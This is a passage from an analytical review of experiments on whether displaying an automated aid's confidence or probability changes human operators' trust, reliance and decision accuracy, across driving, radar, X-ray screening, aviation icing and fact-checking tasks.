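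Explanations can raise trust in other settings, sometimes too far. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people experienced in marking brief disturbances in sleep recordings rated their trust in an AI system at 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. The paper interprets these results as a strong sign of misplaced trust. Explanations give the operator something to examine, which a bare percentage does not, so the study is poor evidence that showing a probability would have the same effect.

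### Success or failure

If the mere mention of error puts operators off, designers could word the same information more favourably. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tested this in a driving simulator. Before each drive, 30 participants read a sentence that described an automated car's reliability in words rather than numbers, as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. A car of medium reliability had "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or a relatively low chance of failure.

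The car then drove through fog towards a junction while the participant played a word game. At the junction it reported whether someone was crossing and suggested braking or going straight on, and the participant had seven seconds to choose. The car was always right for one group of ten, right 75% of the time for another, and right half the time for the third. Each participant made 16 drives, half with each wording, and rated trust on a five-point scale after every drive. The experimenters told participants that each drive used a system from a different supplier, so that experience with one would not affect the next.

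Trust averaged 3.47 after the success wording and 3.56 after the failure wording, which was not a significant difference (p = .092). The car's reliability made a much larger difference, with trust averaging 4.05 for the most reliable car, 3.40 for the middle level and 3.09 for the least reliable. The reliability participants read about always matched how the car then performed, so these averages reflect both. Every group read a statement before driving, so the study cannot show whether disclosing reliability raises or lowers trust.

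Li and colleagues may have missed an effect of the wording because they treated the 480 ratings as independent, although every participant had rated both versions. Comparing each participant's ratings of the two versions would have removed the differences between generally trusting and generally sceptical people, and the small difference between the wordings might then have been significant. But that difference favoured the failure wording, the opposite of what one would expect if talk of failure put people off. In the medium- and low-reliability groups, trust was 0.09 to 0.20 of a point higher with the failure wording in all four comparisons. Participants who had read about a good chance of success may have been more disappointed when the car made a mistake.

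Mentioning failure therefore does not seem to lower trust. The likelihood of failure matters more, and here the objection has better support. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, users trusted the system less, agreed with it less often, and took longer to make diagnoses when it displayed low confidence. Price found the same tendency in her trust ratings.

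These effects come from the displayed values, so openness could still increase trust in systems that mostly display high values. Operators who expect little from a system might trust it more after seeing 95% beside most of its advice. Price's experiment could not have detected such a gain, because her displays never went above 75% and her participants had already heard that the aid was mostly reliable. It also could not have separated the effect of openness from the effect of seeing higher values than expected. To separate the two, experimenters would need a display whose average value matched what the control group already believed about the system's reliability.

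## Accepting or rejecting the advice in each case

The displayed probability clearly affects whether operators accept an individual recommendation. Salvador and Sundstrom (1994), in *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, trained participants to diagnose faults in a network. An automated system then proposed diagnoses, each with a probability, and participants could look at several kinds of information about the network's performance before accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. When the probability was high, participants accepted more diagnoses, examined less of the other information, and were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

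Operators who use the displayed probability sensibly can still accept a larger share of wrong diagnoses when it is high. In the invented example of the calibrated system, operators were twice as likely to accept wrong advice at 95% as at 55%. They still accepted far fewer wrong recommendations at 95% (4, compared with 18), because so little of the advice at that value was wrong.

It can also be sensible to examine less evidence when the displayed probability is high. Checking takes time and is more likely to reveal an error when the probability is low, so an operator who mainly checks low-probability advice finds most of the errors with the least effort. But a wrong diagnosis with a high probability then gets the least scrutiny.

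Every diagnosis in this experiment came with a probability, so the results show only the effect of the value.

### Searching for a hidden target

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, reported how often participants accepted each displayed probability. The 41 students searched simulated radar images for an enemy target. Each image appeared for one second, followed by a message from a detection aid. The message showed the aid's confidence that a target was present (75%, 50% or 25%) as a number on a coloured bar. Participants answered whether they thought there was a target and then learned whether they were right. In a quarter of the trials, they had no help from the aid.

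The displayed values were accurate, so 75% of the images with the 75% message contained a target. The table gives the averages for the clearer of two sets of images. Spain and Bliss report the "target" answers and the false alarms, and the last two columns follow from those figures.

| Aid's message | Images with a target, of 24 | "Target" answers, of 24 | False alarms | Targets found | Correct answers |
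|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 63% | 81% | 70% |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 40% | 64% | 62% |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 26% | 59% | 70% |

As the displayed value rose, participants found more of the targets but also reported more targets that weren't there, which is a shift in bias. Their sensitivity did not rise, since the averages imply a d′ of about 0.9 at 25%, 0.6 at 50% and 0.55 at 75%.

Spain and Bliss describe the additional false alarms as a drawback of displaying the aid's confidence. They compare the effect to automation bias, in which people use a machine's advice as a substitute for thinking. Judging by the last column, participants should have followed the displayed number more closely. Someone who answered "target" to every 75% message and "no target" to every 25% message, without looking at the images, would have been right 75% of the time with either message. The participants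 were right 70% of the time. Their false alarms are a sign of overreliance only if a false alarm does more harm than a missed target.

The aid's reputation affected how much weight participants gave to the number. One group read that the aid was a highly advanced system called SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR, and the other read that it was an obsolete one called CONTRAST DETECTOR. Both versions displayed the same values with the same accuracy. When the images were poor and the aid displayed 75%, participants with the "expert" aid gave 20.3 "target" answers out of 24, and those with the "novice" aid gave 17.8 (p = .05). The gap was similar at 50% and not significant at 25%. With clear images, the reputation made no significant difference.

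### Choosing an uninhabited vehicle

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared the same advice with and without a probability, which neither of the experiments above did, and also measured the effect of the probability's value. In each mission of a simulated military task, 131 students chose which of two crewless vehicles to send to a search area. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, factors whose importance varied between missions, and adjust for conditions such as rain.

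A decision aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B. Participants had 25 seconds to choose, then learned whether the aid's recommendation and their own choice had been right. For 67 participants, the aid also labeled its recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident," which they had learned in training meant 90% and 60%. The other 64 saw only the recommendation.

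Each participant completed 200 missions in two blocks of 100. The aid was right in 75% of missions, and its confidence labels were calibrated. In each block, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were correct, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

| Measure | Group without labels | Group with labels | "Somewhat confident" missions | "Highly confident" missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
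| Correct advice accepted (hits) | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias, c | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.3 s | 11.1 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload, 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 2.44 | 2.57 | not measured | not measured |

The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, or in how usable they found the system. For trust, the result was F(1,129) = 1.11, p = .30. The spread of the ratings implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust of roughly −0.1 to 0.4 of a point, so showing the labels is unlikely to have lowered trust much in this task and may have raised it modestly.

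When the aid was "highly confident", participants who saw the labels accepted more of its correct advice but rejected less of its wrong advice (partial η² = .23 for each). They also decided faster and reported less workload. The effect on bias was larger (F(1,66) = 58.10, partial η² = .47), while the change in sensitivity was not significant (F(1,66) = 1.12, p = .29). Because these participants noticed and used the labels, inattention cannot explain why the groups performed alike.

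### How the shifts cancel

Labels were assigned to missions at random, so the group without labels should have had about the same hit and rejection rates in both kinds of mission. This makes it possible to estimate the labels' effect in a block of 100.

| Missions | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 "highly confident", label visible | 41.0 of 45 | 1.8 of 5 | 44.2 |
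| The same 50 without the label | 39.6 of 45 | 1.4 of 5 | 43.3 |
| 50 "somewhat confident", label visible | 26.1 of 30 | 5.2 of 20 | 40.9 |
| The same 50 without the label | 26.4 of 30 | 5.4 of 20 | 41.0 |

The "highly confident" label led participants to accept about one additional correct recommendation and half an additional wrong one. The "somewhat confident" label led them to accept slightly fewer of both. Overall, participants with labels made about 85 correct decisions per 100 missions, compared with about 84 for those without.

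Participants who become readier to accept advice gain hits but lose correct rejections, so their sensitivity stays the same. The two labels also shift reliance in opposite directions, as the two values did in the invented example, so total reliance barely changes. Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall effect to these opposing shifts cancelling out, since the two labels appeared equally often. They suggest testing a display on which "somewhat confident" is rare.

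Participants who saw labels behaved almost the same as the group without labels when the aid was "somewhat confident", but they were noticeably less critical when it was "highly confident". Their rate of correct rejections was nine percentage points lower in the "highly confident" missions. Only 5 of the 25 wrong recommendations in each block carried that label, so the overall rate was less than two points lower. Participants already knew that the aid was only reasonably reliable, so the "somewhat confident" label may have added little to what they assumed.

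In the invented example, showing the probability raised sensitivity because the operators had no other information and responded strongly to it. But the students could work out the answer for themselves, and during training they had chosen the right vehicle in about 83% of missions without any aid. They adjusted their decisions only a little in response to the labels and remained slightly too cautious about the "highly confident" advice. They were right in about 88% of the missions with that label, but would have been right in 90% if they had accepted all of the advice.

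Sensitivity at the two values cannot be compared as exactly as bias, because each block contained only five wrong recommendations with the "highly confident" label. To calculate d′ for participants with perfect scores, Tatasciore and colleagues used a standard correction that counts rejecting all five as rejecting 90%, and rejecting all 20 wrong recommendations with the "somewhat confident" label as rejecting 97.5%. This lowers the measured sensitivity for "highly confident" advice, so a small real improvement could have gone unnoticed.

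The researchers had also expected participants to check the advice more closely when it was labelled "somewhat confident". In one of the two blocks, the screen included graphs of the aid's calculations, where participants could find a missing weather factor or a wrong figure. The graphs raised sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15, but they helped no more when participants also saw labels. Even with evidence of the mistake in the graphs, participants rejected 75% of the wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident" and 67% of that labelled "highly confident". This difference, together with the shorter decision times, suggests that the "highly confident" label reduced checking, although participants may also have decided faster because they hesitated less.

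### Blue dots and orange dots

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, had already found no overall benefit from showing how strong a recommendation was. Their participants saw images of random blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. In a mostly orange image, each dot had a 52% chance of being orange. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its judgement before the participants gave theirs.

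In the first experiment, the judgement came with a number for the strength of the evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". In the second, other participants saw only the colour. The third repeated the first and added points for correct answers. After exclusions, each experiment had 36 participants, who worked both with and without the aid.

With the aid, sensitivity rose by 0.48 in the first experiment, 0.55 in the second and 0.58 in the third. The displayed probability therefore brought no visible advantage. The gain was 0.07 larger with the plain judgement in the second experiment than with the probability in the first, but the 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 0.41, so the probability may have modestly helped or harmed sensitivity.

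Participants could have done much better. If two judges make independent errors, the best way of combining their evidence gives

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

The participants' own sensitivity was about 2 and the aid's was 3, so the best possible sensitivity with the aid was about 3.6. The participants reached roughly 2.6. They were right in about 90% of cases, slightly less often than if they had accepted every judgement the aid made. The later study *Leaving money on the table* (2025), with 127 participants, varied task difficulty and the aid's reliability. Participants using the aid again performed consistently below the best possible level.

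The unfamiliar number does not seem to explain why participants made poor use of the aid. They knew only that a higher value meant the aid was more likely to be right, and could not have guessed from the screen that, for this aid, 2.14 corresponded to a probability of 99.8% and 0.10 to one of 57%. However, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) compared the raw value with a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating and a verbal description. Performance was similar in every format and still well short of the best possible.

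Because overall sensitivity was equally poor with and without the numbers, Bartlett and McCarley concluded that participants in the 2017 experiments had probably ignored them altogether to save effort. That inference is unsafe, since participants in the vehicle experiment also gained nothing overall from the labels yet responded to them strongly. To test whether people ignored the numbers, researchers would need to compare how often they accepted the aid's judgement at high and low values.

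### Likelihood alarms and the second task

Studies of alarms have produced more favourable results. A binary alarm is either on or off. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, write that most binary alarms go off far too often, and that operators respond by ignoring them, which is unsafe, or by checking every one, which takes time from their other work. Likelihood alarms are meant to solve this problem with graded messages, such as "warning" and "danger", that show the operator how probable the event is.

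Wiczorek and Manzey compared the two kinds of alarm with participants who were also doing another task. In some conditions, participants could check an alarm against the raw data. Bartlett and McCarley cite the experiment as evidence that graded alarms improve performance, as do Tatasciore and colleagues.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the second task explains why this result differs from their own. A person who only has to choose vehicles has time to examine every recommendation, so a hint about which ones need examining helps little. When there is a second task, each check takes time away from it, so a graded message that shows which alarms are probably false helps by letting the person skip some checks.

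This account of why graded alarms help is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many ways besides the number of tasks, including the kind of advice and how often it was wrong. A proper test would give the same aid to people with and without a second task, as Tatasciore and colleagues recommend for future research.

Some results do not fit the explanation well. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, also studied alarms alongside another task, but Bartlett and McCarley list that experiment among those that failed to reproduce the benefit of graded messages. A second task is therefore not enough to produce a benefit, and it may not be necessary. Bartlett and McCarley also mention a visual search aid that ranked possible target locations on five levels and improved performance. Such a ranking helps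 a person decide where to look first, which is useful even without a second task.

Researchers disagree about what one experiment found. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared a binary alarm with likelihood alarms of three and four stages. Tatasciore and colleagues cite the study as showing a benefit, while Bartlett and McCarley cite it as failing to find one. Both could be right if only one of the likelihood alarms did better than the binary one.

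How often the advice is wrong may matter as much as the second task. Wickens and Colcombe point out that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alarms may be false. An operator who knows that a "warning" is usually false has good reason to ignore it when busy. In the vehicle experiment, even advice with the lower label was right 60% of the time, so without further evidence participants should still have accepted it. In an aircraft-icing study by McGuirl and Sarter, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, and confidence information did make pilots less likely to follow wrong advice.

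Checking also has to take considerable time or effort before skipping it saves much. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey used multitask experiments to examine how far performance depends on the proportions of the different alerts and on the time or effort needed to check them. If an experiment adds a second task without controlling these two factors, researchers could easily attribute its results to the wrong one.

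### X-ray screening

In a recent experiment without a second task, a likelihood alarm did worse than a binary one. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked graduate students to search X-ray images of subway passengers' bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items. 30% of the images contained one. The binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". The likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the system was less certain. Each participant saw 100 images with each kind of alarm, and the system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant's group.

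The likelihood alarm's additional messages carry information. At 70% reliability, only half of the images with a binary "Danger" message contained a forbidden item (21 of 42). The likelihood alarm split these images into a "Danger" group, in which 9 of 13 contained a forbidden item, and a "Warning" group, in which 12 of 29 did.

At 70% and 80% reliability, participants' sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two alarms. At 90%, it was significantly higher with the binary alarm (F(1,15) = 12.86, p = .003). Participants with the likelihood alarm had an average d′ of 1.87, below the system's 2.56, so they would have done better by always following its advice. With the binary alarm, they exceeded the system's sensitivity by about 11%.

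Each reliability group had only six participants, so one or two people who misunderstood the messages could have produced the whole drop at 90%. Each person also saw only about 30 forbidden items per alarm, which makes individual d′ scores unstable. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but explains only one exclusion. That student was less accurate than the system, which Zhou took as a sign that he had not understood or followed the instructions. By a similar standard, much of the group that used the likelihood alarm at 90% might have qualified for exclusion.

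Zhou thinks that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion and were of little use when the system was nearly always right. The ambiguous images alone can't easily explain participants' low sensitivity. At 90% reliability, only about 16 of 100 images carried "Warning" or "Possible safe". If participants had followed every clear message, they would have needed to misjudge 13 or 14 of those 16 to bring their sensitivity down to 1.87. Guessing on those 16 would have left it at about 2.4. Either the confusion spread to images with clear messages, or a few participants did very badly.

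Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable systems and binary alarms for highly reliable ones. The data offer some support for the second recommendation, although a larger experiment would have to confirm it. They do not support the first, since the likelihood alarm had no significant advantage at any reliability level. Participants said in interviews that they preferred having the additional information at 70% reliability, but this does not show that it made them more accurate.

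### Quiz teams with two AI systems

In all these experiments, each person received advice from one system. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in tournaments where each team included two AI systems. For one type of question, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw each AI system's answer, with a confidence score and a written explanation, and decided on the team's final answer. The tournaments produced 1,440 such decisions.

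The confidence scores did not strongly predict whether a team switched to an AI system's answer. Agreement between the systems mattered more. Teams switched 82% of the time when both systems gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the systems disagreed, even if one was right. Explanations could also outweigh the scores. In one case, a system with 95% confidence agreed with the players, while another with 80% confidence did not. The players found the second system's explanation better grounded in the question, switched to its answer and were right.

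One of the researchers, an experienced quiz player, watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for their choices. According to an appendix, the confidence score was the reason in 11 of the 682 cases (1.6%) in which a team revised its answer and had a real choice to make. Six of these decisions were correct, but 11 is far too few to judge how well relying on the score works. A score can also influence players who never mention it, so these counts may understate its effect.

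The scores had little room to affect whether teams accepted the advice in this setting. Teams had no answer or were unsure of theirs about half of the time, and they adopted an AI answer in 96% of those cases, so higher scores could hardly have raised that rate. The study was also observational, and an AI system may give both higher scores and better explanations on easier questions.

Ignoring the scores was reasonable in any case. When the players and the AI systems disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest confidence did little better than chance. Different competitors had built the 16 systems, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the systems' confidence scores had no common scale. On one question, one system answered "carbon" with 93% confidence and its teammate answered "nitrogen" with 87%. The players had already said nitrogen, kept their answer and were right.

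## Whether operators' confidence matches the system's reliability

Operators can respond strongly to a displayed probability and still rely on the system too much or too little. More confidence is not always an improvement. A good display would raise the confidence of an operator who is 70% sure of decisions that turn out right 90% of the time, and lower the confidence of one who is 90% sure of decisions that turn out right 70% of the time.

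Researchers often call the match between operators' confidence and the system's reliability "trust calibration", although many do not measure trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, researchers typically vary how trustworthy the system is and count how often people follow its advice. They measure appropriate reliance the same way, so a paper that reports better-calibrated trust may have observed only reliance. Other studies ask operators to estimate how often the system is right.

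### An icing aid for pilots

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, or suddenly lose lift. Sarter and colleagues found that a decision aid helped pilots handle icing when its information was accurate, but when the information was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. Wrong information was especially harmful when the aid told pilots what to do instead of describing the aircraft's condition, and when the icing was of an unfamiliar kind. Pilots therefore needed a way to recognise bad advice.

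In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had two groups of 15 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect icing and help them respond. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues describe this display as a graph showing whether the aid's confidence was high, variable or low.

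Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls due to icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better than the other group. Their better estimates suggest that they knew more about the aid, though greater caution alone could explain the fewer stalls.

The result for the estimates is surprising because the group that did worse had received information about this very quantity. People may not fully believe such a figure once they have seen the system fail. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that decision makers often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and give too much weight to each error. An error that follows a low-confidence warning may count less against the system, since the operator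 was told that the system might be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter's results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

People's experience of a system's accuracy can also outweigh the confidence it displays. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that, in a study by Rechkemmer and Yin, an AI system's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them.

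*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) examines how users' exposure to a decision-support system and the conspicuousness of its errors affect how well they judge its reliability. The study distinguishes the sensitivity of users' estimates, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution, from the estimates' calibration. Someone who estimates 60%, 70% and 80% for systems that are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time is sensitive to the differences between them but underestimates all three. An operator with this bias could reject too much good advice from each system despite ranking them correctly.

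McGuirl and Sarter's experiment has some limits as evidence for displaying probabilities. Both groups had information about the aid's reliability, so the comparison shows the advantage of updated confidence over a general figure, not over no figure. The continual updating may also have contributed to the benefit, because a pilot whose first response fails and who sees the aid's confidence drop has a reason to try something else. A percentage that appears once beside a recommendation would not show that drop.

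According to Tatasciore and colleagues, a common strategy among pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study was to reject all low-confidence advice, which caused problems when that advice was correct. But low-confidence advice was correct only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for high-confidence advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite these figures to explain why McGuirl and Sarter found a benefit while their own experiment, where the corresponding figures were 60% and 90%, did not.

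### When a displayed probability helps

A simple calculation shows how much the two sets of values differ. Suppose an operator chooses between two options, and half of the recommendations carry high confidence and half low. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always means choosing the right one.

| Advice correct at high and low confidence | Accept all advice | Accept high, reject low |
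|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 75% correct | 65% correct |
| 89% and 25% | 57% correct | 82% correct |

With the first pair of values, rejecting low-confidence advice lowers accuracy on those cases from 60% to 40%. With the second pair, it raises accuracy from 25% to 75%. The pilots' crude rule would therefore lower overall accuracy by ten percentage points in one task and raise it by 25 in the other, if half of the advice is low-confidence. That equal split is an assumption of the example, not a feature of the icing experiment, but the rule would still lower accuracy in the first task and raise it in the second with any mix that included low-confidence advice.

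Rejecting advice helps less when there are more options. With three options, an operator who rejected the 25% advice and guessed between the other two would be correct on only 37.5% of those decisions. Overall accuracy would be about 63%, only six points higher than if the operator accepted all the advice.

The large gain in the two-option case also depends on a weakness in the system, which sometimes recommends the less likely option. If a recommendation has only a 25% chance of being right, the alternative has a 75% chance, and a well-designed system would recommend the alternative. Operators could then accept all its advice and score 82% without looking at the confidence display. A calibrated system that always recommends the likelier of two options never displays less than 50%, so operators gain nothing by automatically rejecting its low-confidence advice and need some knowledge of their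 own to improve on it.

Suppose an operator without advice is right in 70% of cases, whatever the system displays. With the 90% and 60% values, the best simple strategy is to accept the advice at 90% and decide alone at 60%. The operator is then right in 80% of cases (the average of 90% and 70%), compared with 75% when always accepting the advice and 70% when always deciding alone.

The general rule compares the displayed probability with what the operator could achieve otherwise. Let q be the displayed probability, h(q) the operator's unaided accuracy in cases with that value, and w(q) the share of all cases that carry it. An operator who uses whichever source is better at each value achieves an accuracy of

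A = Σ w(q) · max[q, h(q)]

Without the display or any other clue to when the advice is wrong, the operator can only follow the system every time or decide alone every time. The display therefore improves accuracy only if the system is more accurate than the operator at some displayed probabilities and less accurate at others. If one of them is more accurate at every probability, the operator should always use that one's judgment, whatever the display shows.

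Overall accuracy does not show which of these situations applies. In each row below, the operator is right 70% of the time on average, and the system displays 90% in half the cases and 60% in the rest.

| Operator's accuracy alone, at 90% and at 60% | Accept all advice | Accept at 90%, decide alone at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 75% | 85% |
| 70% and 70% | 75% | 80% |
| 80% and 60% | 75% | 75% |
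| 85% and 55% | 75% | 72.5% |

Displayed probabilities are most useful to an operator who performs best on the cases where the system performs worst. This might be true of a doctor who can examine the patient when the system has only a photograph. But if the system's confidence is low because the case is hard for everyone, the operator may do no better than the system, and may even do worse.

The rule holds only if the displayed probabilities are calibrated, operators know roughly how good their own judgement is, all errors are equally serious, and deciding alone takes no extra time. It also treats following the advice and ignoring it as the only options, although operators might combine the advice with their own evidence.

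Operators who know when they are guessing can do better than the rule suggests. Suppose the operator with 70% accuracy is 90% accurate in half of the cases and guesses in the rest, whatever probability the system displays. If she can tell when she is guessing, she can take the 60% advice in those cases and decide for herself in the others. She will then be right in 75% of the cases displayed at 60%, and 82.5% overall. If she always feels more than 90% sure, she will ignore the display and be right only 70% of the time. How much the display helps therefore depends partly on how well her confidence in herself matches her accuracy.

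### When people and the system find the same cases hard

Operators had no such advantage in an early experiment on machine learning. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, and how many people out of ten with each characteristic had a high income. They practised on 20 people and then judged 40 more, earning a small bonus for each correct final answer and losing a smaller amount for each wrong one.

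In the main part, participants made a prediction, received information from a model, and chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half of them saw a sentence giving the model's confidence as the number of times out of ten it was correct on similar people. The researchers checked that these figures matched the model's actual accuracy. They selected cases so that the model's confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

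Participants who saw the model's confidence switched to its prediction more often (F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035). The increase came from cases in which the model was more than 80% confident. Between 50% and 80%, the display made little difference. Participants who did not see the confidence switched at about the same rate at every confidence level. The interaction between showing the confidence and its level was strong (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001). In the vehicle experiment, the effects of high and low labels had cancelled out, but here no comparable decrease offset the increase at high values.

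The pattern was the same when participants had to delegate the decision without knowing the model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the confidence display calibrated people's trust, but they measured reliance, by counting switches and agreements.

Showing the model's confidence helped participants calibrate their reliance on it but had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final decisions. The model was right in 75% of the cases and participants alone in 65%. Contrary to what Zhang and colleagues had expected, participants did not improve on the model when its confidence was low.

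Participants relied on the model more when its confidence was higher, which counted as good calibration but was of little use in this task. They were less accurate than the model at every level of model confidence, although the gap was smaller in the low-confidence cases. Accepting every prediction would have made them right 75% of the time, and they could not expect to improve on this by taking over when the model was unsure. In the high-confidence cases, following the model was a good idea, but participants had usually reached the same answer already, so switching to the model's answer more often changed few decisions.

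Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding the person's marital status from one version of the model and marking it on the screen as extra information for the participant. This made no significant difference to how often people used the model. In a separate test, leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it cannot have helped the participants much either.

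In a smaller second experiment, nine people saw how much each fact had contributed to the model's prediction, but not the model's confidence. They switched about equally often at all confidence levels. The researchers had hoped participants would doubt a prediction when no fact had contributed strongly to it, but participants do not seem to have done so. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

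Later papers have largely accepted Zhang and colleagues' interpretation. *Referential Uncertainty* attributes the lack of a gain to people and the model having no complementary abilities, and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that showing confidence is not enough to improve joint decisions. Zhang and colleagues left to future research the crucial test with people who know things the model does not.

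Medicine may provide such a case. Gor and colleagues cite work by Tschandl and others in which AI assistance with confidence scores made diagnoses more accurate than assistance without them. This would follow from the rule if the doctors were more accurate than the system when its confidence was low. Confirming that explanation would require comparing the doctors' unaided accuracy with the system's at each level of the system's confidence.

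### Too much confidence in one's own judgement

Operators who misjudge their own ability may not benefit from a calibrated display. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, then saw an AI system's answers, and then saw explanations. They knew the system had previously been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose to only 49.8% when they saw its answers and was 48.8% after they saw the explanations, but their confidence rose over the three stages.

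Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to change it when the AI disagreed. Each additional point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. This makes sense if confident answers are more often right, but the low overall accuracy suggests that many of them were wrong. If the system was as accurate on these questions as in the past, participants would have done far better by accepting all its answers. However, the 76% was only an overall figure, and the reported test statistics imply only about 27 participants.

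In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied this problem using a probability for each case. In the first of two experiments, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia articles, some of which the collection's compilers had made false. For each statement, participants saw the probability that it was true according to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities and explained to participants what calibration meant.

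Participants could search the web before giving their own probability on a slider. They then learned whether the statement was true. Each correct classification earned them 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities improved their chances of winning another $20.

Overall, participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). But their accuracy differed from the AI's at individual displayed values. The table compares participants' estimated accuracy with the accuracy of following the AI at several of these values. The display gave the probability that the statement was true, so following it at 0.24 means answering "false".

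| Displayed probability of "true" | Following the AI | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

Participants beat the AI when it was uncertain, which the rule requires for a display to help. When the probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to follow the AI. They therefore had useful knowledge of their own but relied on it too often.

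Participants' stated probabilities were also too extreme. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The mismatch was worst among people who had not consulted any outside source. Their confidence remained badly calibrated even though they saw a calibrated probability on the screen and received feedback after every statement.

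People may underuse an AI's probability because they doubt the AI or because they are too sure of themselves. Both biases lead them to reject good advice, so researchers cannot tell the two biases apart by counting rejections. Agarwal and colleagues separated them by estimating how strong people's own evidence was. In their second experiment, participants judged some statements without the AI's assessment, and the researchers compared these judgements with the ones made about other statements with the AI's help.

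A simplified version of their model uses log odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, and the log odds are the logarithm of this ratio. The model is

log odds(final) = b · log odds(AI) + c · log odds(own evidence)

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources make independent errors, an ideal decision maker gives each source a weight of 1. A value of b below 1 means that the person relies too little on the AI, and a value of c above 1 means that the person relies too much on their own evidence.

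The table applies the model to a case where the AI puts the probability of "true" at 80% and the person's own evidence alone would put it at 30%. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights for their online participants and compared them with those from a 2023 study of professional radiologists.

| Decision maker | Weight on AI, b | Weight on own evidence, c | Final probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
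| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Online participants | 0.8 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 41% |

Correct reasoning leads to the answer "true", which both groups would reject for different reasons. The online participants gave the AI nearly enough weight and their own evidence far too much. The radiologists judged their own evidence roughly correctly but made little use of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. The two studies also involved different tasks and systems, so the contrast may not be due to expertise.

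Using a more flexible version of the model, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much each bias lowered the online participants' accuracy. Removing the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, removing the neglect of the AI by only 0.1, and perfect reasoning by 2.2. A better idea of how often they themselves were wrong would therefore have helped these participants more than a display that increased their trust in the AI.

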